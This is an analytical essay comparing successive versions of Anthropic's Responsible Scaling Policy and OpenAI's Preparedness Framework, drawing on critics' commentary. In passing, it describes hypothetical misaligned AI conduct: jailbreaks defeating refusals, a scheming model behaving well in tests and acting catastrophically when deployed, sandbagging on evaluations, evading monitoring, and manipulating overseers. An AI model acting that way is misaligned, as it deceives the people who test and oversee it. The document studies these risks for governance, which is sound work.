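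The new policy also requires Anthropic to map the ways an attacker could misuse the system, build several layers of defence, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable. Stein-Perlman described the result as "more meta", because Anthropic had moved from naming safeguards towards promising a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. He thought this was "OK", because it is hard to work out in advance what the right safeguards are and how to verify them. He was also pleased that Anthropic had published non-binding descriptions of the safeguards it planned, and thought they looked good so far.

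### The LeCun test

Stein-Perlman's main worry was that a promise to make a good argument depends on who judges the argument. He took the LeCun test from *The Checklist* (2024), an essay that the leader of a technical safety research group at Anthropic published six weeks before the new policy took effect. In its original form, the test requires a policy to work even if the person in charge of carrying it out thinks the concerns are nonsense.

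Version 2 would give such a person a lot of discretion, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide on thresholds and safeguards without approval from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stein-Perlman described the process as little more than "CEO and RSO decide" and said that strong third-party audits would be more ambitious. Another reader asked why Anthropic had not given the decision to the board or the Trust, and suggested appointing the officer for a single three-year term during which they could not be dismissed.

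Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic objected that he knew of no outside body able to do such an audit. He said that Anthropic had promised to seek expert feedback and was funding new evaluators, but that for now an audit was a "fabricated option". Stein-Perlman answered that METR was interested in trying, but had previously worked under a confidentiality agreement and without enough access for a proper evaluation. He said Anthropic could give METR better access before deployment and let it publish its findings.

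Someone from METR then joined the discussion and supported parts of both arguments. They said METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. But they said companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, and that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that nobody could do anything useful. METR could, for example, review a draft policy or place an employee inside a company to observe its procedures. This reply weakens the claim that audits were unavailable, although a full audit of every model was probably not possible in 2024.

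Anthropic added one outside check, a third-party review roughly once a year that would cover whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures but "not substantive outcomes". A company whose chief executive did not believe in the risks could pass such a review by filing every report on time. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Stein-Perlman welcomed the written promise but wished Anthropic would not use such agreements at all.

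### The ASL-3 security standard

A reader who doubted that Anthropic would keep its original security commitments asked whether they had changed. Stein-Perlman replied that the company had "abandoned various specifics" and that the new standard was "more vague and meta". He thought it was closer to discussing "security themes" than to making a firm if-then commitment, and was too vague for him to feel good about. That criticism also applies to version 1, where Anthropic introduced its list of measures with "We commit to the following security themes".

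He had also found a promise that Anthropic had not kept. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would publish a fuller list of its security measures after the research institute RAND released a report on protecting model weights. RAND released the report in late May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Anthropic had dropped specifics, but thought the new text was "notably less vague on the most important aspects". Version 1 mostly referred to "non-state attackers". In version 2, Anthropic names the groups it must defend against, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not have to defend against state programmes that specifically target the company, or against about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Greenblatt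 also thought version 2 was clearer about how Anthropic had to model threats and validate its defences. He still expected the policy to fail the LeCun test, because the guidance on audits was too imprecise.

Stein-Perlman then changed his mind. He wished that strong promises about particular measures were the best approach, but he now thought more general commitments were better, because nobody yet knew which measures would matter most and a company that committed to specific ones too early would waste resources. Strong general commitments would, however, need external audits. He had already accepted this reasoning for deployment, so his new position was more consistent.

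Greenblatt's point answers the charge of vagueness, but a revision can make a clause both clearer and weaker. Under version 1, advanced attackers such as states should not be able to steal the weights "without significant expense". Anthropic dropped that requirement for states that target the company. If one of these states could steal the weights cheaply, Anthropic would fall short of the old standard but could still meet the new one. By contrast, a footnote to version 1 already excluded the ten or so non-state groups.

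Anthropic left these attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. This may well be true of a state that already has a weapons programme, but that state could still pass the weights to someone else. Stein-Perlman did not consider Anthropic's security at ASL-3 "a huge deal", which may be why he didn't pursue the point.

### "Strictly worse"

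The LessWrong commenter who called the change "strictly worse" had never considered version 1 binding. If a model triggered an evaluation, Anthropic could decide that the test had been "overly conservative" and write a new one. But version 1 at least seemed to tie the company's response to test results. In version 2, the commenter argued, "practically nothing is predefined", and everything depended on the personal judgement of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The commenter thought Anthropic should have presented any weakening as something closer to an apology.

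Another forum user objected that version 1 did not fully specify the evaluations either, and that Anthropic had not promised to design them before training. The user added that Amodei had not gained the power to declare any model safe, because staff must first write a report arguing that the model is below the threshold, which he and Kaplan then accept or reject. The original commenter agreed and retracted both claims, but maintained that the if-then commitments had become weaker, because a 50% pass rate was a more objective trigger than the outcome of an internal process that the policy barely described.

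The correction about Amodei's role is accurate but offers limited reassurance, because the people who write the report work for him. The reversed burden of proof counts for more in version 2's favour. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it. Staff must also make a compelling case that they have not overlooked a threat that carries substantial risk. Under version 1, a danger that nobody had written a test for could not trigger anything. The new duty is more demanding on paper, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether Anthropic has met it.

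The commenter also disliked language such as "unable to make the required showing," which could mean, in plain words, that a model might be terribly dangerous. Anthropic had also promised to explain why its tests gave the results they did, which the commenter said was still an open scientific question for most tests.

The forum user who defended the new process found one clause slightly worse. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place immediately, version 2 permits interim measures that give "the same level of assurance", but it sets no time limit, so these measures could replace the required safeguards indefinitely. Under version 1, if Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a deployed model, it had to stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses. An emergency would also have led to a review and a change of policy.

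Version 2 strengthened one part of the pause commitment and weakened another. Anthropic now says it "will delete model weights" if interim measures cannot adequately reduce the risk of theft, whereas version 1 left senior staff to decide whether the danger merited deletion. But the company had earlier promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. Version 2 commits it only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders", which would do little to help if a pause became expensive.

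### The promise to define ASL-4

In version 1, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations "before we first train ASL-3 models". The company used this promise to justify leaving the higher levels undefined. It did not need to describe every future danger in 2023 as long as it defined each level before building a model that might approach it.

Anthropic wrote in version 2 that it was "currently working on defining" the thresholds for ASL-4 and would add them to the policy. Before deploying a model that had crossed an ASL-3 threshold, it would test the model against these "forthcoming" thresholds. One of Stein-Perlman's readers asked whether Anthropic had removed the requirement to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

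Anthropic's second policy removed the explicit deadline for defining the next danger level, so the company can now create the first ASL-3 model before it has defined that level. Some of the old protection survives, because the company must carry out a follow-up test before it deploys the model or trains others above the threshold, and it needs a defined level to test against. But the clause is weaker, and whoever defines the level that determines whether a finished model can be released would be under pressure to release it.

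### The rule for lowering safeguards

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from version 1, in which the company said it could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible.

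The 2024 marginal-risk clause applies much more easily. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so poses a serious risk to the world. The other developer could be an ordinary competitor, and Anthropic no longer has to consult a government first.

Anthropic's argument that it would add little to the risk is plausible if a rival already offers a model that helps novices build weapons. But the clause also covers a rival that is only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Anthropic's model might then be the first dangerous one available, in which case it would add considerably to the risk. If several companies reasoned this way, each could cite the others to justify lowering its safeguards. Anthropic had warned of such a "race to the bottom" in version 1, writing that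 dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the new clause was "fine" but wanted Anthropic to distinguish staying behind the frontier, where it adds little to the danger, from trying to win a race against irresponsible developers. In such a race, a responsible company might be right to take substantial risks if this reduced the total risk, so requiring its own contribution to be small would make no sense. The emergency clause in version 1 came closer to this second case, which the new reasoning does not fit.

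He also wanted a much stronger version of the accompanying promise to acknowledge the overall risk. As written, the promise could be met with a general statement about the dangers of AI and a lobbying campaign. To make the clause harder to use, he thought Anthropic should plan to sound the alarm, for instance by stating how many deaths per year it expected to cause. The figure should sound totally unacceptable, and the only justification for going ahead would be that inaction was even more dangerous.

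Anthropic listed neither this clause nor the new wording on ASL-4 among the "most notable changes" in its changelog. In 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider, cited escape clauses of this kind as evidence that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones.

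## April 2025: readings of OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, sixteen months after the beta and shortly before releasing its o3 model. Stein-Perlman called the new text "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the new version "still feels on net like a step backwards".

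Neither Mowshowitz nor Stein-Perlman expected the framework to stop OpenAI's leadership from doing what it wanted. They disagreed mostly about how good the beta had been. In December 2023, Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the beta exceeded his expectations, although he thought its Critical thresholds were too high. Stein-Perlman thought that parts of the beta were confused and that OpenAI had ignored other parts, so he saw little loss when the company deleted them.

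### Two thresholds instead of four levels

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It planned to grade a model Low, Medium, High or Critical on each, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if every grade with safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if every such grade was High or lower.

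Version 2 has only the High and Critical thresholds, which apply to what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm is "net new" if people could not already cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021, and "irremediable" if nobody could feasibly put it right. Abilities that don't meet all five criteria can become "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds.

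OpenAI said in its changelog that it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is true of Low, but under the beta's release rule, only models rated Medium or below could be released. Mowshowitz accepted that the two levels might have no function, since every new model would be at least Low and everyone agreed that Medium models could be released. He still missed them as part of a scale, which he had used to estimate how dangerous GPT-4 Turbo was in each category, with answers between 1.5 and 2.2 out of 4. Stein-Perlman didn't discuss the lost levels and noted only that High and Critical still trigger responses. Outsiders lose some warning because they can no longer see a model move from Low to Medium before it reaches High.

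### The new release rule

Under the beta, OpenAI was to test its safeguards by rerunning its dangerous-capability evaluations on the safeguarded model. Stein-Perlman called this "totally inadequate". A model that has learned to refuse may look harmless when testers simply ask it for help with a weapon, but a user can still get that help by using a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusals. His criticism was slightly harsh, because the beta also told testers to look for the "worst known case" in safeguarded models, which could include jailbreaks. But OpenAI now agrees that the method was "flawed".

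In version 2, OpenAI replaced the second grade with a process. Staff identify the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For misuse, the company can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

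Stein-Perlman thought these were valid ways to prevent misuse, but he couldn't tell how much evidence OpenAI would need. He wrote that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" didn't help, because any level of dangerous capability calls for sufficiently minimising the risk.

Mowshowitz called the new rule a "rather large retreat on the commitments" but also "not a functional change". These statements are compatible. Both versions let OpenAI release a model with High capabilities once it had safeguards that reduced the risk, so he was right that the old text already permitted the new practice. The retreat concerned the safeguards themselves, which the beta didn't specify. He had hoped that writing a plan would make OpenAI realise that ordinary safeguards were inadequate and that it might have to remove the dangerous ability itself. Instead, OpenAI listed ordinary safeguards and indicated that they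 would probably be enough.

Press coverage made the change look bigger. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". They did not mention that this limit applied to a model's risk with its safeguards in place.

This clause is better described as "vaguer" than "weaker". The beta defined Medium in writing for each risk, so an outsider could at least compare published test results with that definition. Version 2 has no comparable definition of a sufficiently small risk, but it does require OpenAI to explain why each safeguard works, which the beta did not.

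Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at the Critical level, where OpenAI must halt development until it has specified some. He wanted the company to say so if it agreed, and any halt to begin before a model reached the threshold. OpenAI did write that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that update was still unfinished in August 2026, when Astra may already have reached the threshold.

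### Persuasion

The beta's High threshold for persuasion was a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and its Critical threshold was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in version 2 and did not keep it even as a research category.

OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of the new version, says that OpenAI will instead rely on its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as influence operations.

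Mowshowitz was "definitely not okay" with OpenAI removing persuasion. He had considered it one of the best parts of the beta, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. The only technical reason he could find for the removal was that persuasion's harms were not "instantaneous or irremediable". He could see why OpenAI might leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts, but he argued that a very persuasive model could persuade people not to try. It could also convince its testers that it isn't very persuasive. He thought society could not prepare for a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning.

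Stein-Perlman thought that dropping persuasion "seems right". He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less about models that change people's views, which he thought had been OpenAI's focus. Mowshowitz was mainly worried about a model manipulating the people who are meant to control it. Stein-Perlman did not dismiss that danger, so their views are closer than their verdicts suggest.

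In the beta, OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. Version 2 mentions both under research categories, with deception in "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering in "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Neither has a threshold that would stop a release, so version 2 is weaker here even for a reader who doesn't care about political persuasion.

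Goldman and Kahn found the same split among outside experts. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception when language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher found OpenAI's approach reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. These are good reasons not to set a precise threshold, but weaker reasons to stop studying persuasion within the framework, since OpenAI created the research categories partly for abilities it cannot yet measure well.

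### Unknown unknowns

The beta also called for a continuous search for catastrophic risks that OpenAI had not yet identified. The sample scorecard included a graded row for "unknown unknowns." OpenAI dropped the heading in version 2, though it still reviews its tracked categories periodically and when it learns something significant.

Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI had removed the category for unidentified dangers because it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". Mowshowitz thought the company had lost sight of the category's purpose, which was to treat such dangers as a threat in their own right. Under version 2, OpenAI can act only on dangers it has identified. He thought this would fail against a system more intelligent than its developers, because such a system could cause harm in ways they hadn't listed.

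The beta only partly did what he wanted. Its governance rules required the Preparedness team to look for unknown risks and then argue for adding new categories, so most of the response still depended on identifying the danger first. The scorecard's row for unknown risks was closer to his idea, but OpenAI never defined what a High grade there would mean. The deletion removed a duty to keep looking and a grade that nobody could have assigned in a principled way.

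### Autonomy and self-improvement

OpenAI split the beta's "model autonomy" category into three. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to research categories. OpenAI argued that self-improvement could speed up AI progress in a way that is hard to track, and that it is tested differently from the other two. It did not consider the threat models for those two mature enough for full tracking.

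Mowshowitz agreed that the three were distinct but strongly disliked the demotion. In his view, a report published that week on RepliBench, a new benchmark for autonomous replication, showed that models were close to this ability. He thought OpenAI should define High and Critical levels even for risks it couldn't yet measure, and judge those risks qualitatively. For replication, he suggested keeping the beta's definition of Critical, a model that can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction.

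Stein-Perlman wrote that adding the research categories "seems good", but he gave no reason and didn't assess them individually. He worried that models would undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice, and thought OpenAI had no real plan for this. His approval makes sense for the categories that were additions, such as "Sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Mowshowitz's reading fits the texts better on autonomous replication. The beta required OpenAI to stop developing a model with this ability until it had reduced the risk, while version 2 lists making replication a tracked category as the "potential response".

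### Where the thresholds moved

Both reviewers also judged the thresholds that remained. The table paraphrases the main definitions.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or helps someone with basic training create a threat | Helps a novice with basic training create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
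| Biological and chemical, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone create a known threat, or completes the whole production process with suitable equipment | Same, without "helps anyone create a known threat" |
| Cybersecurity, High | Finds high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out such operations from a detailed strategy | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws |
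| Cybersecurity, Critical | Develops exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets | Same, but with "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software projects |
| AI research, High | Carries out open-ended machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
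| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computation needed | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had strengthened the biological and chemical thresholds and that the definitions made more sense. The wording is clearer, and the comparison with 2021 stops a model from looking safer just because other AI tools have improved. But the thresholds don't seem stronger. A model that helps experts develop a novel but fairly weak threat, and doesn't help novices, was High under the beta but is below High in version 2. OpenAI also deleted one of the three ways to reach Critical.

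Stein-Perlman found the High threshold unclear, because "novices" might mean 0.01% of them or all of them. He had no opinion on the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories. Mowshowitz could accept the removal because he considered biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats. OpenAI's reason for the removal was that nuclear weapons development involves classified knowledge and physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, so the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

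Mowshowitz thought the cybersecurity thresholds were "essentially unchanged", but OpenAI seems to have tightened Critical, since a model can attack many important systems long before it can attack all software. Stein-Perlman still considered Critical extremely high. He also objected that High requires a model to automate attacks, when a model could make human hackers far more effective without doing so. The beta's Medium level had covered that case, giving the example of a model that more than halves the time needed for key tasks, but reaching Medium did not restrict release.

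Stein-Perlman was content with the High threshold for AI research because he did not find models below it frightening in this respect. Mowshowitz noticed that a baseline of 2021 instead of 2024 would have put existing models very close to it. He was more worried about the Critical threshold, which he considered much higher than before. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a new generation of models every four weeks. He calculated that if this pace had to continue for several months before OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, at least three generations would have passed by then. He had since learned that OpenAI intended the speed-up test only as a backstop. The main test requires a superhuman research scientist, which is also more demanding than the fully autonomous one required in the beta.

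### Safeguards against a misaligned model

The beta had one sentence on misalignment, which required dependable evidence that a model would not start Critical-level tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". In version 2, OpenAI added safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, which apply when a model reaches High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to escape its sandbox or evade monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

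OpenAI can meet the standard by supporting "one or more" of these claims for each plausible route to severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It reliably applies human values in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions, and the instructions rule out the harm.
- Human and AI oversight would detect and stop a harmful action.
- Restricted permissions and isolation prevent the model from taking the action.

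Stein-Perlman considered the attention to internal use much better than the "extremely frustrating" sentence in the beta. But he was very concerned about the claims based on values and on following instructions, because OpenAI proposed to support them with red-teaming and the behaviour of earlier models. A scheming model could behave well in nearly every case and take a catastrophic action so rarely that testers would probably never see it, but it could still happen once the model was in wide use. Because a single claim can be enough to meet the standard, one bad argument could make the standard ineffective. He thought oversight and isolation were more promising but expected serious flaws in how OpenAI would assess them.

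Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI acknowledged misalignment risks in several categories but required these safeguards in only one. He had little objection to a rule that lets a company deploy a model if it shows that the model can't cause severe harm, but he doubted that the defences would hold. He thought OpenAI should not even consider releasing a capable model that was already trying to undermine its safeguards. He called it "madness" to make containing such a model the main plan, though he thought containment was reasonable as an extra layer of defence.

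This change makes the framework stronger, because under the beta OpenAI could use a High model internally without any specific protection against misalignment. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether the new clause requires misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy, because OpenAI seems to connect the safeguards to that ability in a passage on research categories. The same ambiguity was at issue in a 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026).

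### The marginal-risk clause

OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause that was not in the beta. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the reduction publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

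Stein-Perlman approved of the clause. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but he preferred a company that promises to say so publicly and provide evidence. He thought the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. In any case, he thought the framework was too weak for this exception to free the company from much.

Mowshowitz was more hesitant, but he understood the reasoning and especially liked the public acknowledgement. He wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain exactly which promise it was abandoning and why. He also noted that two companies could each claim to be more protective than the other. To prevent this, he suggested that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's and that its safeguards should include all of the rival's and more, with a trusted third party to check. Without such limits,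 OpenAI could use a rival far behind it as an excuse.

Critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn were harsher. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival partly addresses their criticism, but OpenAI could meet it with few safeguards if the rival has almost none. The promise not to increase the overall risk is more important, and OpenAI itself assesses whether the risk would increase.

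The clause has tighter conditions than the one Anthropic introduced in 2024, which Anthropic could use when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold. But OpenAI's framework also seems to let a rival's release affect ordinary decisions about safeguards, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The rules for those decisions don't include the public acknowledgement that both reviewers valued.

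### Audits and the leadership's discretion

Under the beta, "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit OpenAI's evaluations and safeguards, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or when the leadership or the board requested it. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release "warrants" deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for their opinion.

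Stein-Perlman called the new clause on outside evaluations "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. Mowshowitz said the clause left OpenAI many ways to avoid a meaningful evaluation. For example, it could decide against an outside evaluation, or give the evaluators very little time and then disregard what they found. He thought the second had become a pattern. Both thought the change weakened the commitment, and the texts support them. The honesty is a small consolation, though, because under version 2 outsiders can no longer accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise when it skips an audit.

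In both versions, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, can decide without the advisory group, and the board can reverse the decision. Mowshowitz had wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board to each hold a veto, and he summed up the arrangement as "Sam Altman's call". Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted, and doubted that any of the internal bodies would object and succeed. Neither of them mentioned that version 2 omits a small check from the beta, under which the leadership was to consult the board when it appointed the advisory group.

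### Fine-tuned models and the incomplete changelog

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed a change in how the company tests its models. In the beta, OpenAI promised to run evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", meaning copies with extra training in, for example, weapons design. Under version 2, testers should match the access that attackers are likely to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI keeps the weights of most of its models private, so it could skip this testing for most releases.

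In the earlier *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler praised OpenAI as the only company to have made the promise, but found limited evidence that it was keeping it. Without such tests, he argued, companies underestimate how dangerous their models could become. One commenter replied that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because users later build better tools around the model. That justifies leaving a margin for error, but not skipping a version that the company could create itself.

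After version 2 came out, Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Goldman and Kahn reported. He was still happy overall that the company had updated the framework. He accepted that people could disagree about whether tests of fine-tuned models are necessary, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped its commitment to these tests.

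His complaint about the changelog is correct. In the relevant item, OpenAI says that it will "provide more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and will consider a range of techniques, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning. The announcement doesn't mention it either, and Goldman and Kahn's article contains no reply from OpenAI. The closest thing to a reason is the framework's statement that tests should approximate what real attackers could do.

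Mowshowitz liked that principle but pointed out that such a test can clear a model only under the conditions the testers assumed. If they assumed no fine-tuning, OpenAI should say so and test again when customers can fine-tune the model. OpenAI does list enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework, which leaves theft as the main gap. A thief could train stolen weights for a particular attack, and OpenAI might have underestimated what the weights could do when it decided how well to protect them. Stein-Perlman mentioned the old promise only in a footnote, to say that OpenAI had ignored the "fine-tuned" part.

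Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete, though he didn't list the omissions. A comparison of the two texts shows that the changelog leaves out the change to third-party audits, the end of the Preparedness team's monthly reports, and the removal of a rule about how often to test. Under the beta, OpenAI was to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Under version 2, it tests every covered model before deployment, and tests earlier versions of a model only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. The changelog does list some less flattering changes, such as a lower priority for safety drills, which the beta had recommended at least once a year.

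Stein-Perlman regretted the loss of the beta's emphasis on forecasting, which would have given OpenAI time to prepare safeguards. He also criticised the second framework's statement that a test result is a lower bound on a model's abilities. He wrote that this is correct, but that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, which would require a safety buffer, a conservative allowance for what better methods might reveal. With a buffer, OpenAI wouldn't have to rush all its tests before each release, as it had in the past.

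### The affordance analysis

Five months after the release, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) published a more formal analysis of the new text, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible for particular people. They coded only version 2 and did not compare it with the beta.

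They gave each passage a verb for how strongly it pushes someone towards an action or away from it. "Allow" is neutral and the weakest. "Encourage" is stronger, followed by "request" and then "demand", which nobody can work around. On the negative side are "discourage" and "refuse", and a refusal is as firm as a demand. They did this for the leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. These are some of their codings for the leadership:

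| Passage in version 2 | Coding |
|---|---|
| The leadership appoints the advisory group | Requests that the leadership alone determine who carries out risk evaluations |
| The leadership can make decisions without the advisory group | Allows the leadership to bypass risk evaluations |
| The leadership can reject the group's recommendations, under board oversight | Allows rejection; requests accountability to the board's committee |
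| OpenAI removes the terms "low" and "medium" | Encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities without additional safeguards |

The researchers also compared the framework with 24 categories of AI risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks described in earlier research. They found that OpenAI requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three, only allows evaluation in the other 18, and demands nothing in any category. They concluded that reducing AI risks effectively requires stronger governance than the industry's self-regulation.

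The count is low partly because the framework covers only severe harm, while the 24 categories include toxic content and environmental harm. OpenAI addresses lesser risks in other parts of its safety work. The text also doesn't fully support two of the codings. OpenAI's leadership can bypass the advisory group, but version 2 still says that every covered model undergoes automated evaluations before deployment. The beta explicitly permitted the release of Medium models, so removing the word "medium" hardly encourages OpenAI to do something new.

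The researchers are correct, by their definition, that OpenAI demands nothing, but this is largely because the framework is voluntary. They stress that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of every company's framework, so the top of their scale can't distinguish a firm promise from a loose one.

The lower part of the scale would be more useful for comparing versions. Coded the same way, the beta's promise of third-party audits would probably be a "request", and the new clause, which lets OpenAI decide whether a release warrants outside testing, would be closer to "allow". The method would be less likely to catch the higher Critical threshold for AI research, because both versions require OpenAI to halt development and only the ability that triggers the halt has changed.

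## Spring 2025: readings of Anthropic's minor revisions

Anthropic revised its policy twice in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March and version 2.2 on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. On its website, Anthropic calls the first revision "minor updates" and the second "a minor revision". Both were much smaller than the October 2024 rewrite, but outside readers accused the company of abandoning an early promise and of lowering its security standard just before it had to meet it.

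### Version 2.1: thresholds above ASL-3

The March revision mostly concerned models too dangerous for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic added a threshold for a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model reaches this threshold if a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could use it to come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

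Anthropic also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. In October 2024, it had said that a model that could either replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-3 security, and probably more. Under the revision, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A model that could dramatically accelerate progress needed at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states.

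The split strengthened the policy for the more powerful model. It slightly weakened the policy for the less powerful model, because Anthropic no longer said that it expected that model to need more than ASL-3. The stronger policy was also incomplete, since Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standards and planned to describe them in a future update.

### The promise to define the next level

In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it develops ASL-N models. In 2023, it had promised to work out the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It now considered the commitment an "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities don't fall into distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

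The objection to levels is fair, but it doesn't explain the change in timing. Under the new promise, Anthropic updates the list "in parallel with" the upgrade, when it may already have the dangerous model. Anthropic could have dropped the levels and still promised to define the next threshold in each area before training a model that reaches the current one.

A freelance journalist raised the dropped promise in the article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The journalist objected that Anthropic was applying ASL-3 safeguards to a model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist included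 this reply but answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4.

Both sides have a point. The thresholds Anthropic added or separated in March were the ones it expected to require ASL-4, and it could compare Claude Opus 4 with them when it announced that the model did not need that standard. But the policy still lacked the tests and most of the detail about the safeguards. Anthropic had therefore only partly kept its 2023 promise when it formally withdrew it in the same revision.

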